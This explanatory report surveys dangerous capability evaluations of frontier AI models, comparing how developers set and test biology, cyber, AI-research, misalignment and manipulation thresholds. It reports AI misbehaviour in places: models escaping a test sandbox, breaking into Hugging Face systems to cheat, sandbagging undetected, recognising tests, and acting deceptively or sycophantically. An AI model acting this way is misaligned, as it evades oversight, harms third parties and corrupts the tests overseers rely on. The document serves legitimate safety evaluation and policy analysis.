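# Dangerous capability evaluations of frontier AI models: which risks are tested and how well

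## What dangerous capability evaluations are and how they inform a release

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause catastrophic harm or help someone else cause it. Developers run these tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available, mostly before release. The results help them decide who may use a model and what protections it needs. The tests most often cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes an evaluation (a structured test in one area) from the wider assessment, in which experts work out what the results mean for risk.

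Besides what a model can do, it is worth knowing what it tends to do and whether the safeguards around it hold. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article by Carter Musheno for the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that ability and tendency vary separately, since an obedient model may help a malicious user do harm while a disobedient one may pose no danger. Ability and tendency can also combine, as in an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models taking an internal hacking test escaped their isolated environment, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

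Safeguards can change while the model stays the same. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models respond to 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some benign. In early November 2026, one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the benign prompts to about 57%. A developer can produce such a jump by adjusting a filter, without changing what the model knows about biology. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) therefore makes separate claims about whether its models have strong covert abilities, how much harm their known misbehaviour could do, and whether the company's controls would limit it. Dangerous capability evaluations help assess the first claim.

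### History

The practice took shape in 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources, and found them ineffective at it. In May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, proposed that developers test models for dangerous capabilities and for the tendency to use them. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September. The framework tied levels of capability to required safeguards, and the company promised to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements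 of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

### From threat model to decision

An evaluation starts from a threat model, an account of who could cause which harm and how. The CSIS article describes a ladder whose rungs are expertise, money, materials and access, leading to a gate where the harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. A state laboratory already has much of what it needs and a novice has almost nothing, so the same model can make the harm feasible for the laboratory while the novice remains far from it. A model may explain uranium enrichment to a novice, for example, but the novice would still need centrifuges.

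The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards. Thresholds stand in its safety framework, a policy on what it tests for and what it does about the findings, which California law now obliges large developers to publish. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company calls CB-1 and CB-2 for short:

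- **CB-1, known weapons.** The model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain weapons with serious catastrophic potential and to use them.
- **CB-2, novel weapons.** The model can stand in for the scarce expertise that now holds back the development of new weapons as destructive as COVID-19 or worse. A team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could get from design to deployment without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

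Anthropic applied them to Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026), the report a developer publishes with a model, including its safety tests, classifies it as CB-1 but not CB-2. This classification relies on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had assessed three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Those weaknesses, and the scores in the next paragraphs, are results for Mythos 5.1, not Opus 5.5. They come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with stricter and looser safeguards.

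Evaluators cannot test an actual weapon, so they use proxy tasks. For known weapons, Anthropic used long design tasks in virology, virology questions with images, and a test involving DNA order screening. For novel weapons, it used two tasks on unpublished biological sequences, in which the model had to predict how a sequence would behave or design a better one. Experts and non-experts also worked through scenarios with the model, and the experts rated how much it had helped.

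A score is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the performance of human experts or earlier models. On the virology questions with images, experts averaged 0.221 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. On the two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above 0.80, the threshold Anthropic set for notable ability. The baseline for one of the sequence tasks came from 57 people at the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5.1 passed their 75th percentile at design and their 90th at prediction, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human at prediction.

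The experts were less impressed. The biologists gave the model's help a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means the rare insight of a world-leading specialist. Two of the chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and another gave it 0. No expert in Anthropic's testing has yet given any model a 4.

Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passes the threshold for known weapons, so it treats the model as though it does. The decision on novel weapons rests on weaknesses that experts and other testers found. The model rarely produced new ideas, went along with whatever framing the user supplied, and made plans that were too optimistic until someone challenged them. It sometimes misreported the conclusions of earlier studies, and some of its figures proved to be guesses. There is good reason to doubt that the model can replace an expert,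 because spotting these errors takes expertise that a team without one is likely to lack.

One result from the same testing points the other way. An outside organisation, Frontier Design Group, paired PhD biologists with experts in using language models and gave the teams 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of generalists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, though the specialists kept a modest edge because they noticed technical problems that the model missed. Helping generalists match ordinary specialists on a defensive plan is far short of replacing a world leader in weapons design, but it is still an example of a model substituting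 for expertise, which is what CB-2 is about.

The developer makes the final decision. Under Anthropic's policy, a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves deployment decisions based on the risk assessments. Opus 5.5 was released with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR as external testers. METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks to judge how much the model might speed up AI research. METR stated that this work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic's claim that outside findings are consistent with its own determination on AI research is therefore weaker than it may sound.

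### What a result can prove

Test results are better at ruling out a danger than at establishing one. If a harm requires a certain step, and a model fails even an easy version of that step after testers have done all they can to help it succeed, then the model cannot supply that step to an actor who lacks it. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a bottleneck assessment. For example, if experts believe that novices fail because they lack laboratory skill, testers check whether the model enables novices to carry out laboratory procedures.

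A developer can save work by comparing the model with one it has already assessed. Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 fell short of the threshold for automated AI research because it scored below Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. The argument is sound when the new model is clearly weaker. Opus 5.5 is about as capable as Mythos 5.1, so any mistake in the CB-2 rating of Mythos 5.1 carries over to that of Opus 5.5. An outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. But the review noted that the decision may depend on the opinions of fewer than ten experts, and objected that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities.

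Failing a step rules out a capability only if the capability requires that step and the model failed because it was unable to do it. A model may also fail because it refuses, so Anthropic ran its expert sessions on a helpful-only version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. That version seemed to show the disqualifying weaknesses somewhat more strongly than the final model, and this modestly lowered the company's confidence in its conclusion. A model may also fail because the testers gave it too little time or computing power, a shortfall in what the field calls elicitation. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that the human participants in the sequence task had two to ten times the resources of the model. If so, the score understates what the model could do.

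A model that succeeds at a stand-in task may still fail at the real one, because the stand-in leaves out much of what makes the real task hard: getting materials, working with one's hands, and recovering from failed attempts. Anthropic calls its sequence tasks necessary but insufficient indicators. It plans to drop the DNA screening test, partly because the automatic grading can pass designs that would not work and reject approaches that might. OpenAI is similarly careful about a test of whether GPT-6.2 can invent methods in computational biology, which it describes as "a useful proxy" for open-ended scientific creativity (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*).

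Two studies reported by CSIS show how wide the gap can be between writing a protocol and carrying it out. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. That trial used models from mid-2025, so we can infer little from it about current ones. But it shows that a good written protocol is poor evidence that someone will complete the laboratory work.

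Developers can narrow the gap with what the Frontier Model Forum calls a threat simulation. Novices attempt a long, safe imitation of the harmful process, some with the model and some without, and the difference in success between the two groups is the uplift. This method doesn't require developers to guess the right bottleneck, but it is slow and expensive. Anthropic skips uplift trials for some models when it thinks they are unlikely to change the assessment.

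Dangerous capability evaluations were most useful for release decisions when models were weak, because a developer could point to a failed test and argue that the model was incapable of serious harm. Developers lose that argument as scores rise. Mythos 5.1 passed the marks for notable ability on most of the tests for known weapons, so Anthropic can no longer rule out CB-1, although the same tests cannot show that a novice with the model would succeed. Anthropic now bases its case for release on safeguards: filters that block dangerous exchanges, controls on who may bypass them, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and protection of the model against theft. It judges the remaining risk low but not negligible.

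Assuming the worst and protecting against it is a reasonable policy, but it can leave the public knowing less about what models can do as they become more capable. Once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, Anthropic may spend less time testing whether a model has crossed it. The company also did not run its automated AI research tasks on Mythos 5.1, after recent models had beaten the highest human baselines on many of them. It relied instead on its staff's experience with the model and on internal measures of the pace of progress, many of which it does not publish.

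### The developers' scales

The consequences of crossing a threshold depend on which company set it. The table compares the levels for biology and chemistry. The wording for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta is from METR's December 2025 collection, and Anthropic's is from its July 2026 policy.

| Developer | Level | Meaning | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats | Safeguards before deployment, security controls during development |
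| OpenAI | Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process for a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention | Safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release |
| Anthropic | CB-1 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain and use known weapons | Filters, access controls, security against theft |
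| Anthropic | CB-2 | Replaces the scarce expertise needed for novel weapons | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability level | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds mitigations |
| Meta | Moderate and high | Gives some degree of uplift towards a defined threat scenario | Depends on the level |
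| Meta | Critical | Uniquely enables someone to carry out a threat scenario | Meta stops development if it cannot mitigate the risk |

Google DeepMind also uses alert thresholds, which are test results indicating that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next round of testing. A model that reaches an alert threshold has not necessarily reached the critical capability level.

The companies' scales are not interchangeable, even where they use the same words. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind against a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's CB-2 against a world with only the best models of 2023. Meta's critical level requires that the model *uniquely* enable the harm, which, read literally, makes the rating depend on what other tools exist. On Microsoft's four-step scale, also in METR's collection, a model is Critical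 if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to make and use a known weapon. OpenAI rates a model High if it helps novices with known weapons.

A developer's own scale can also change. In 2025 Anthropic's upper threshold, then called CBRN-4, concerned substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The current one, CB-2, concerns a well-funded team that lacks a world-class specialist. Anthropic has also changed how it responds to these thresholds. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations alone. For CB-2, the recommendations include security strong enough to keep even well-resourced attackers from exploiting a stolen model. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 over more kinds of use,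 and policy recommendations to governments on detecting such threats early.

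## Which risks each developer tests for

A capability threshold matters only if the developer tests for the danger it describes, and developers differ widely in what they test. The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July edition covers nine companies, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. The Institute searched the documentation of one flagship model from each company for tests in five domains: biology and chemistry, cyber, automated AI research, scheming and misalignment, and manipulation. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and a scheming model does so covertly.

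The table below starts from that comparison and adds what OpenAI and Anthropic have published since. The months, all in 2026, show how recent the evidence is. "Not mentioned" means the Institute found nothing on the domain in the model's documentation, though the company may have run tests without publishing them. The Institute does not treat radiological and nuclear weapons as a separate domain, so "none listed" means only that neither the Institute nor the developer lists a test for them.

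| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Radiological and nuclear | Cyber | Automated AI research | Scheming and misalignment | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | High (Nov) | None listed (Nov) | Critical (Nov) | Astra High, Sol below High (Nov) | Tested, no formal rating (Nov) | Not mentioned (June, for GPT-5.5) |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1, not CB-2 (Sept) | None listed (May, for Opus 4.8) | Tested, no formal threshold (Sept) | Risk low (Sept) | Risk low (Sept) | Tested, no formal threshold (June, for Opus 4.7) |
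| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below alert threshold (June) | Tested, under the same rating as biology (June) | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached (June) | Below alert threshold (June) | Below alert threshold (June) | Below alert threshold (June) |
| Meta, Muse Spark | High without safeguards, moderate or lower with them (June) | None listed (June) | Moderate (June) | Moderate or lower, as part of loss of control (June) | Moderate or lower, as part of loss of control (June) | Social engineering only, under cyber (June) |
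| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Tested, no rating (June) | None listed (June) | Tested, no rating (June) | Not mentioned (June) | Tested, no rating (June) | Tested under misalignment, no rating (June) |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | Tested, no details (June) | None listed (June) | A benchmark score, not a risk assessment (June) | Not mentioned (June) | Not mentioned (June) | Not mentioned (June) |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Not mentioned (June) | None listed (June) | Not mentioned (June) | Not mentioned (June) | Not mentioned (June) | Not mentioned (June) |
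| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | Not mentioned (June) | None listed (June) | Not mentioned (June) | Not mentioned (June) | Not mentioned (June) | Not mentioned (June) |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | Not mentioned (June) | None listed (June) | Not mentioned (June) | Not mentioned (June) | Not mentioned (June) | Not mentioned (June) |

Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed its system card that week. His review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), has sections on biology, automated research, alignment risk, cyber and malicious influence campaigns, so Anthropic's coverage appears to be as broad as before. The entries for the other seven companies date from June or earlier, and later models may have changed them. xAI's entries are based on the Grok 4.1 card from November 2025. The Institute did not include Moonshot, another Chinese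 developer.

Comparing entries within a column can mislead, even after allowing for the different scales, because the ratings can measure different things. OpenAI's High and Critical describe what a model can do, while Anthropic uses "low" for misalignment to describe how much risk remains, taking its monitoring into account. Meta reports both kinds of rating for biology and chemistry, so Muse Spark appears there both as high and as moderate or lower.

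### Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

Five of the nine companies, including OpenAI and xAI, describe tests in biology. OpenAI prioritises biology because biological threats could be more severe, according to the Future of Life Institute. xAI emphasises it because the potential scale of harm is probably greatest there and frontier models may make it much easier for newcomers to cause that harm.

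Developers usually test chemical risks less than biological ones. In a comparison from late 2025, the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic had run no chemical evaluations on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.7, in 2026, the company brought in two chemists alongside nine biologists, but its other weapons tests all concerned biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on biological and chemical capabilities, but the headings for its main evaluations mention only biological ones. A rating for "biology and chemistry" is therefore weaker evidence about chemical weapons than about biological ones.

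Google DeepMind is the only company for which the Institute lists radiological and nuclear tests. In 2025 the company's experts asked Gemini 2.5 Pro open-ended questions on both subjects, and its questions for the Gemini 3 models again covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI and Meta define the risk as biological and chemical. The name of Anthropic's old CBRN-4 threshold included radiological and nuclear weapons, but CB-1 and CB-2 leave both out. Developers plausibly neglect nuclear weapons because people who want to make them are held back more by a lack of materials and equipment, such as centrifuges, than by a lack of knowledge. That argument is less persuasive for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

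The companies also place the burden of proof differently. Meta rated Muse Spark high because it could not rule out that releasing the model without safeguards would substantially contribute to one of its threat scenarios. Anthropic treats its recent models as CB-1 for much the same reason. Google DeepMind put Gemini 3.1 Pro below its alert threshold because it judged that the model gave accurate and often actionable information, but not sufficiently new or complete instructions for the critical stages. Two equally capable models could therefore receive different ratings, depending on whether the company requires evidence of danger or of safety.

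OpenAI has rated its flagship models High in biology since GPT-5 in 2025. It kept GPT-5.5 below Critical because the model fell short of preset thresholds on tests of autonomous laboratory and design work, although it beat the baselines on some tests of knowledge. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol are still rated High. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, observed that scores had fallen slightly on the tests for High and risen slightly on those for Critical. Mowshowitz doubted that the models deserved a Critical rating but was not confident, and worried that they might recognise the tests and deliberately underperform.

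### Cyber

The same five companies describe tests for cyber risk, the area where OpenAI's ratings rose fastest. By June 2026 OpenAI had rated GPT-5.5 High but not Critical, because the model could not independently produce complete, working attacks on well-protected real systems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, similarly reported that the strongest models could find vulnerabilities and pieces of an attack but could not carry out a complete attack on such systems. Eight weeks later, OpenAI announced its first Critical rating in cyber in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

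A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI set out before the release:

- **Finding and exploiting flaws.** Without human intervention, the model can find flaws of all severity levels that the defenders do not know about, and develop working ways to exploit them, in many well-protected critical systems.
- **Planning and carrying out attacks.** Given only a high-level goal, the model can devise and execute new strategies for complete attacks on well-protected targets.

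GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol are both rated Critical. OpenAI still released them on 17 November, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

Anthropic tests its models extensively for hacking ability, although it has no formal threshold for cyber. In May, it listed the areas it assessed for Claude Opus 4.8 under its safety framework: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment. In September, it judged Mythos 5.1 its strongest model yet in cyber, and it gives the general public only the more heavily safeguarded version, Fable. While training Opus 4.7, it experimented with selectively reducing the model's hacking ability.

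It is hard to justify the lack of a threshold by arguing that the danger is small. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working exploits without human guidance. Anthropic responded by restricting access. But without a threshold set in advance, outsiders cannot check whether the company tightened those restrictions when it should have.

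Google DeepMind does have a threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro triggered the early warning for it without reaching the critical level, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had in 2025. Meta rated Muse Spark moderate because it found the model would not materially change the threat from network break-ins, large-scale exploitation of critical flaws, or fraud. xAI gave no rating but reported that Grok 4.1 performed much like other frontier models and well below human experts.

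Z.ai is a borderline case. It published a score for GLM-5 on CyberGym, a public benchmark on finding vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Anthropic includes CyberGym in its assessment of cyber risk, but the Institute found that Z.ai's score was unrelated to risk assessment. This overlap suggests that cyber results are so common partly because developers may also want them to show how well their models work with code. A hacking score in a technical report therefore does not prove that the developer considered how someone might misuse the model.

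### Automated AI research

In the July comparison, only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reported on automated AI research. They are concerned that a model could speed up the development of its successors. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Meta judged Muse Spark too limited for the sustained, creative work that might accelerate AI development "beyond Meta's ability to evaluate it". On this view, automated research could also undermine the other evaluations, because a company that loses track of its models' progress can no longer test them properly.

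The companies look for different signs of the danger. Google DeepMind has separate levels for a model that accelerates research and one that automates it. It infers from low scores on a narrow set of research tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unlikely to do much of either. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic asked whether AI had brought a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, and whether the model was close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, especially the senior ones. It answered no to both. It based the second answer on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who drew on conversations with employees and observations of their work.

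OpenAI judged that GPT-5.5 had no plausible chance of reaching High in AI self-improvement, the company's name for this domain, and in July it rated all three GPT-5.6 models below High as well. In November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High and GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, below High. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI described Astra as the first model it was deploying externally at that level. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for admitting the result but doubted that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough if they were badly needed.

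Anthropic still judged the risk from automated research low in September. OpenAI rated an ability and Anthropic rated a risk, so the two companies may agree about what their models can do. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's treatment of automated research for the November models under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". "Autonomy Threat Model 2" is Anthropic's term for the danger from automated research.

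xAI reported nothing on automated research for either Grok 4 or Grok 4.1, and the Institute urged it to add such tests. For Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, the Institute found no mention of the subject at all.

### Misalignment and manipulation

Five companies test for misalignment, but few attach firm consequences to the result. Google DeepMind has two levels for what it calls instrumental reasoning, and it tests for them by measuring a model's stealth and situational awareness. It treats both levels as exploratory and has not specified how much risk it would accept, because the research is at an early stage. OpenAI gives a similar reason for keeping sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms in tests, outside its tracked categories. It classes sandbagging as a research category, meaning one that needs work now so that the company can deal with severe harms later. The GPT-5.6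 card also classes undermining safeguards as a research category.

Although OpenAI assigns no rating in this area, its tests give some cause for concern. They found GPT-5.5 slightly more misaligned than earlier models, though without evidence of severe problems. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor, because it could underperform undetected when testers instructed it to. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had. This gives OpenAI reason to trust its other test results less, including those in biology and cyber.

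Anthropic rates overall misalignment risk, and its rating has risen from very low to low. It described the risk from Claude Opus 4.7 as very low, though higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. In July Anthropic still considered the risk from Claude Fable 5 very low, and found no new concerning alignment properties in Claude Opus 5. By September it rated the risk from Mythos 5.1 as low. The ratings are not quantified, so an outsider cannot tell how large the increase is.

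xAI tests for deception and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Grok 4.1 did worse than its predecessor in both deception and manipulation, by the Institute's account. xAI assigned no risk tier to these results, and the Institute found no procedure at the company linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

The July comparison was the first to treat manipulation as a separate domain. Google DeepMind is the only company in it with a formal level for manipulation, and that level is also exploratory. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at changing people's beliefs than a comparison without AI, but no better than Gemini 3 Pro, and it stayed below the alert threshold. Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 on two kinds of political influence campaign, one to suppress votes and one to polarise a country, and concluded that a person would still have to direct most of the steps.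 Meta's cyber tests included social engineering, the use of deceit to get information or access from people. The Institute found no mention of manipulation in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Meta changed the most between Llama 4 and Muse Spark. Its documentation for Llama 4 mentioned expert-designed tests for weapons of mass destruction, but the Future of Life Institute found no rating and no description of the tests' method or scope. The documentation contained slightly more detail on cyber risks and nothing on automated research or misalignment. For Muse Spark, Meta devoted more than fifty pages to chemical and biological weapons, cyber risks and loss of control. It compared the model with others and tested a helpful-only version. The report made Meta the fourth company to cover automated research.

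The leading companies' risk ratings rose more than the range of risks they tested for. OpenAI already tested GPT-5 for biology, cyber and self-improvement risks, but rated only biology High. By November 2026, it rated its strongest model Critical for cyber and High for self-improvement. Anthropic added chemists to its testing, and Google DeepMind added tests of manipulation.

xAI stood still or slipped back. It reported on much the same subjects for Grok 4.1 as for Grok 4, and the Institute lists a persuasion game among the tests for Grok 4 but not for Grok 4.1. DeepSeek and Alibaba both had new flagship models by mid-2026, yet the Institute found no mention of dangerous capability tests for either the old or the new ones. For both GLM-4.6 and GLM-5, Z.ai indicated that it had tested the version it released, without further details. Mistral, new to the comparison in 2026, reported nothing.

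Chinese rules may explain part of this gap. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national standard in China on catastrophic risks from frontier models or how to assess them. A draft standard in Shanghai names several dangerous capabilities, including deception, self-improvement and help with biological and chemical weapons, but would require tests only for cyber. A Chinese developer can therefore comply with the rules and publish nothing on most of the domains in the table. Regulation cannot explain the whole gap, though, because Mistral is French and the European Union's code of practice asks its signatories for state-of-the-art evaluations.

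### Models used only inside a company

The Institute compared only models released to the public, because companies disclose too little about internal ones. This restriction matters most for automated research and misalignment, since a model can speed up or sabotage its developer's work even if no one outside the company has access to it. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, began in an internal test.

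Because of this restriction, the comparison's column for Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 and omits Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had with restricted access. When Anthropic assessed the misalignment risk of Opus 4.7, it considered eight ways the model might cause harm. Six came from its earlier assessment of Mythos Preview. General release added only two, the model's use in other developers' research and its use by major governments. By Anthropic's analysis, then, most of the routes to harm existed before the public had access to a model of this kind.

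OpenAI has disclosed more about internal use since the summer. In July the Future of Life Institute recommended that the company evaluate the risks of internal use before a model spreads widely among its staff, not afterwards. The OpenAI card for GPT-6 Astra describes several steps in that direction:

- A model must pass alignment tests before internal use, and then goes through a period of restricted access before more staff can use it as a coding agent.
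- OpenAI encrypts the saved versions of the model and limits who can reach them.
- Automated monitors watch every run in which the model uses tools, and alert people who can stop it.

OpenAI introduced its first new controls after the Hugging Face incident and strengthened them soon afterwards, when it determined that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. It also paused work that did not yet comply. Some work with Astra models had evidently begun before the stricter rules took effect, so the new tests could not have guarded against harm during that period.

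Other companies have taken smaller steps. Google DeepMind has extended its safety framework to internal deployment, and its outside testers have tried scenarios that imitate AI research inside a company. Anthropic monitors how its employees use its models and reviewed an internal trial of Opus 4.7.

Outsiders learn about these measures mainly from documents that accompany a release. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but only by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified model. OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as its first *externally* deployed model rated High for self-improvement. That description doesn't reveal whether an earlier model reached that level inside the company and, if so, how long staff used it.

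## Question sets on biology and chemistry

Much of the evidence behind the biology ratings comes from question sets, in effect written exams for models. OpenAI uses four to judge whether a model is High, and takes the results as a guide to chemistry too. Question sets are cheap and quick to run. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the nonprofit SecureBio gained access to the model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings on the model's biological abilities and safeguards four days later.

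### How a question set is built and scored

A question's format determines how much guessing helps. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a guesser is right a quarter of the time. Some sets list several statements and ask for every true one, with no credit for a partly correct selection. Someone who marks statements at random then gets a four-statement question right one time in 16, and a ten-statement question one time in 1,024. Short-answer questions nearly eliminate lucky guesses, but a person or another model has to grade the answers, and both make mistakes.

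Question writers also decide whether to publish their questions. Anyone can inspect and rerun a public set, but its questions and answers may end up in a model's training data. Holding questions back avoids most of that risk, but outsiders then have to trust that the questions are good. Text-only tests also don't measure how well a model interprets images, although laboratory workers often have to judge what they see.

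Finally, evaluators need to measure how well people do. "Better than experts" can mean better than the average expert, the expert at the 80th percentile, or the panel's consensus, which is the most common expert answer to each question. The consensus is usually a demanding standard because the other experts tend to outvote one expert's mistakes.

### The main sets

In SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a model has to identify what went wrong in a laboratory scenario or what to do next. OpenAI uses 322 of the test's questions, some with images, each followed by four to ten statements. Virologists who had PhDs or were working towards them wrote the questions and reviewed each other's. They aimed to test knowledge that is important for competent laboratory work and hard to find on the web, according to TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks scores on the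 test.

LAB-Bench, a question set from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers practical skills in biology research, such as reading figures and working with genetic sequences. One part, ProtocolQA, uses common published laboratory procedures with a serious error added to each. Each question describes the result and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI rewrote 108 of these multiple-choice questions as short-answer questions to make them harder and more realistic.

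The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of multiple-choice questions that Li and colleagues released in 2024. Its biology and chemistry questions test knowledge that the researchers chose as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge.

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench around procedures that are not available online. PhD scientists wrote out procedures they had used themselves, and changed at least several steps in any that came from a publication. They then wrote three questions about each procedure, introducing an error and describing the failed outcome. OpenAI also worked with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to make an unpublished set of 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the kind people pick up from colleagues or by trying a procedure themselves.

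### What developers chose

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on the virology questions, ProtocolQA and its two unpublished sets, with expert baselines, and used the same four sets for GPT-6 Astra. xAI relied on public sets for Grok 4.1, partly in text-only form. OpenAI's choice gives better evidence of ability, because a model is less likely to have seen the questions and its scores can be compared with those of experts. Text-only scores are also hard to compare with expert baselines from sets that include images. The advantage of xAI's choice is that outsiders can check public sets.

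An earlier Anthropic card included virology questions with images and part of LAB-Bench, which was not among the company's main tests of known-weapons ability for Claude Mythos 5.1. The Virology Capabilities Test is the closest to a common standard, since major developers share it through the Frontier Model Forum, but they have not always used it in the same form. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) records that Google DeepMind used a version with a single correct answer in its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while OpenAI asked for every true statement. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, even where the underlying questions are similar.

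### Scores and baselines

The table gives recent scores from OpenAI, Anthropic and SecureBio. Where GPT-6 Astra has two figures, the second counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Question set | Questions | Expert baseline | Model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322, select all true statements | Mean 22.1%, 80th percentile about 31% (36 experts) | GPT-6.2 Astra about 61%, refusals excluded (Nov); Claude Mythos 5.1 58% (Sept); GPT-6 Astra 55.8% or 63.1% (Sept) |
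| ProtocolQA, short-answer version | 108 | 80th percentile 54% (19 experts) | GPT-6 Astra 41.4% or 45.4% (Sept) |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60, multiple choice | Consensus 80% | GPT-6 Astra 63.3% or 90.0% (Sept) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156, short answer | 80th percentile 36.4% (12 experts) | GPT-6 Astra 48.4% or 63.5% (Sept) |

The strongest models now score more than twice as high as the average expert on virology questions. SecureBio's chart shows Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest, at around 60%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%.

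GPT-6 Astra fell short of the expert mark on ProtocolQA, which tests errors in well-known published procedures, but passed it on TroubleshootingBench, which tests errors in unpublished ones. Most of the difference comes from the experts, whose marks on the two sets are nearly 18 points apart, while the model's scores are 7 points apart. The two sets used different expert panels and different questions, so the results don't show that the model handles obscure procedures better than familiar ones.

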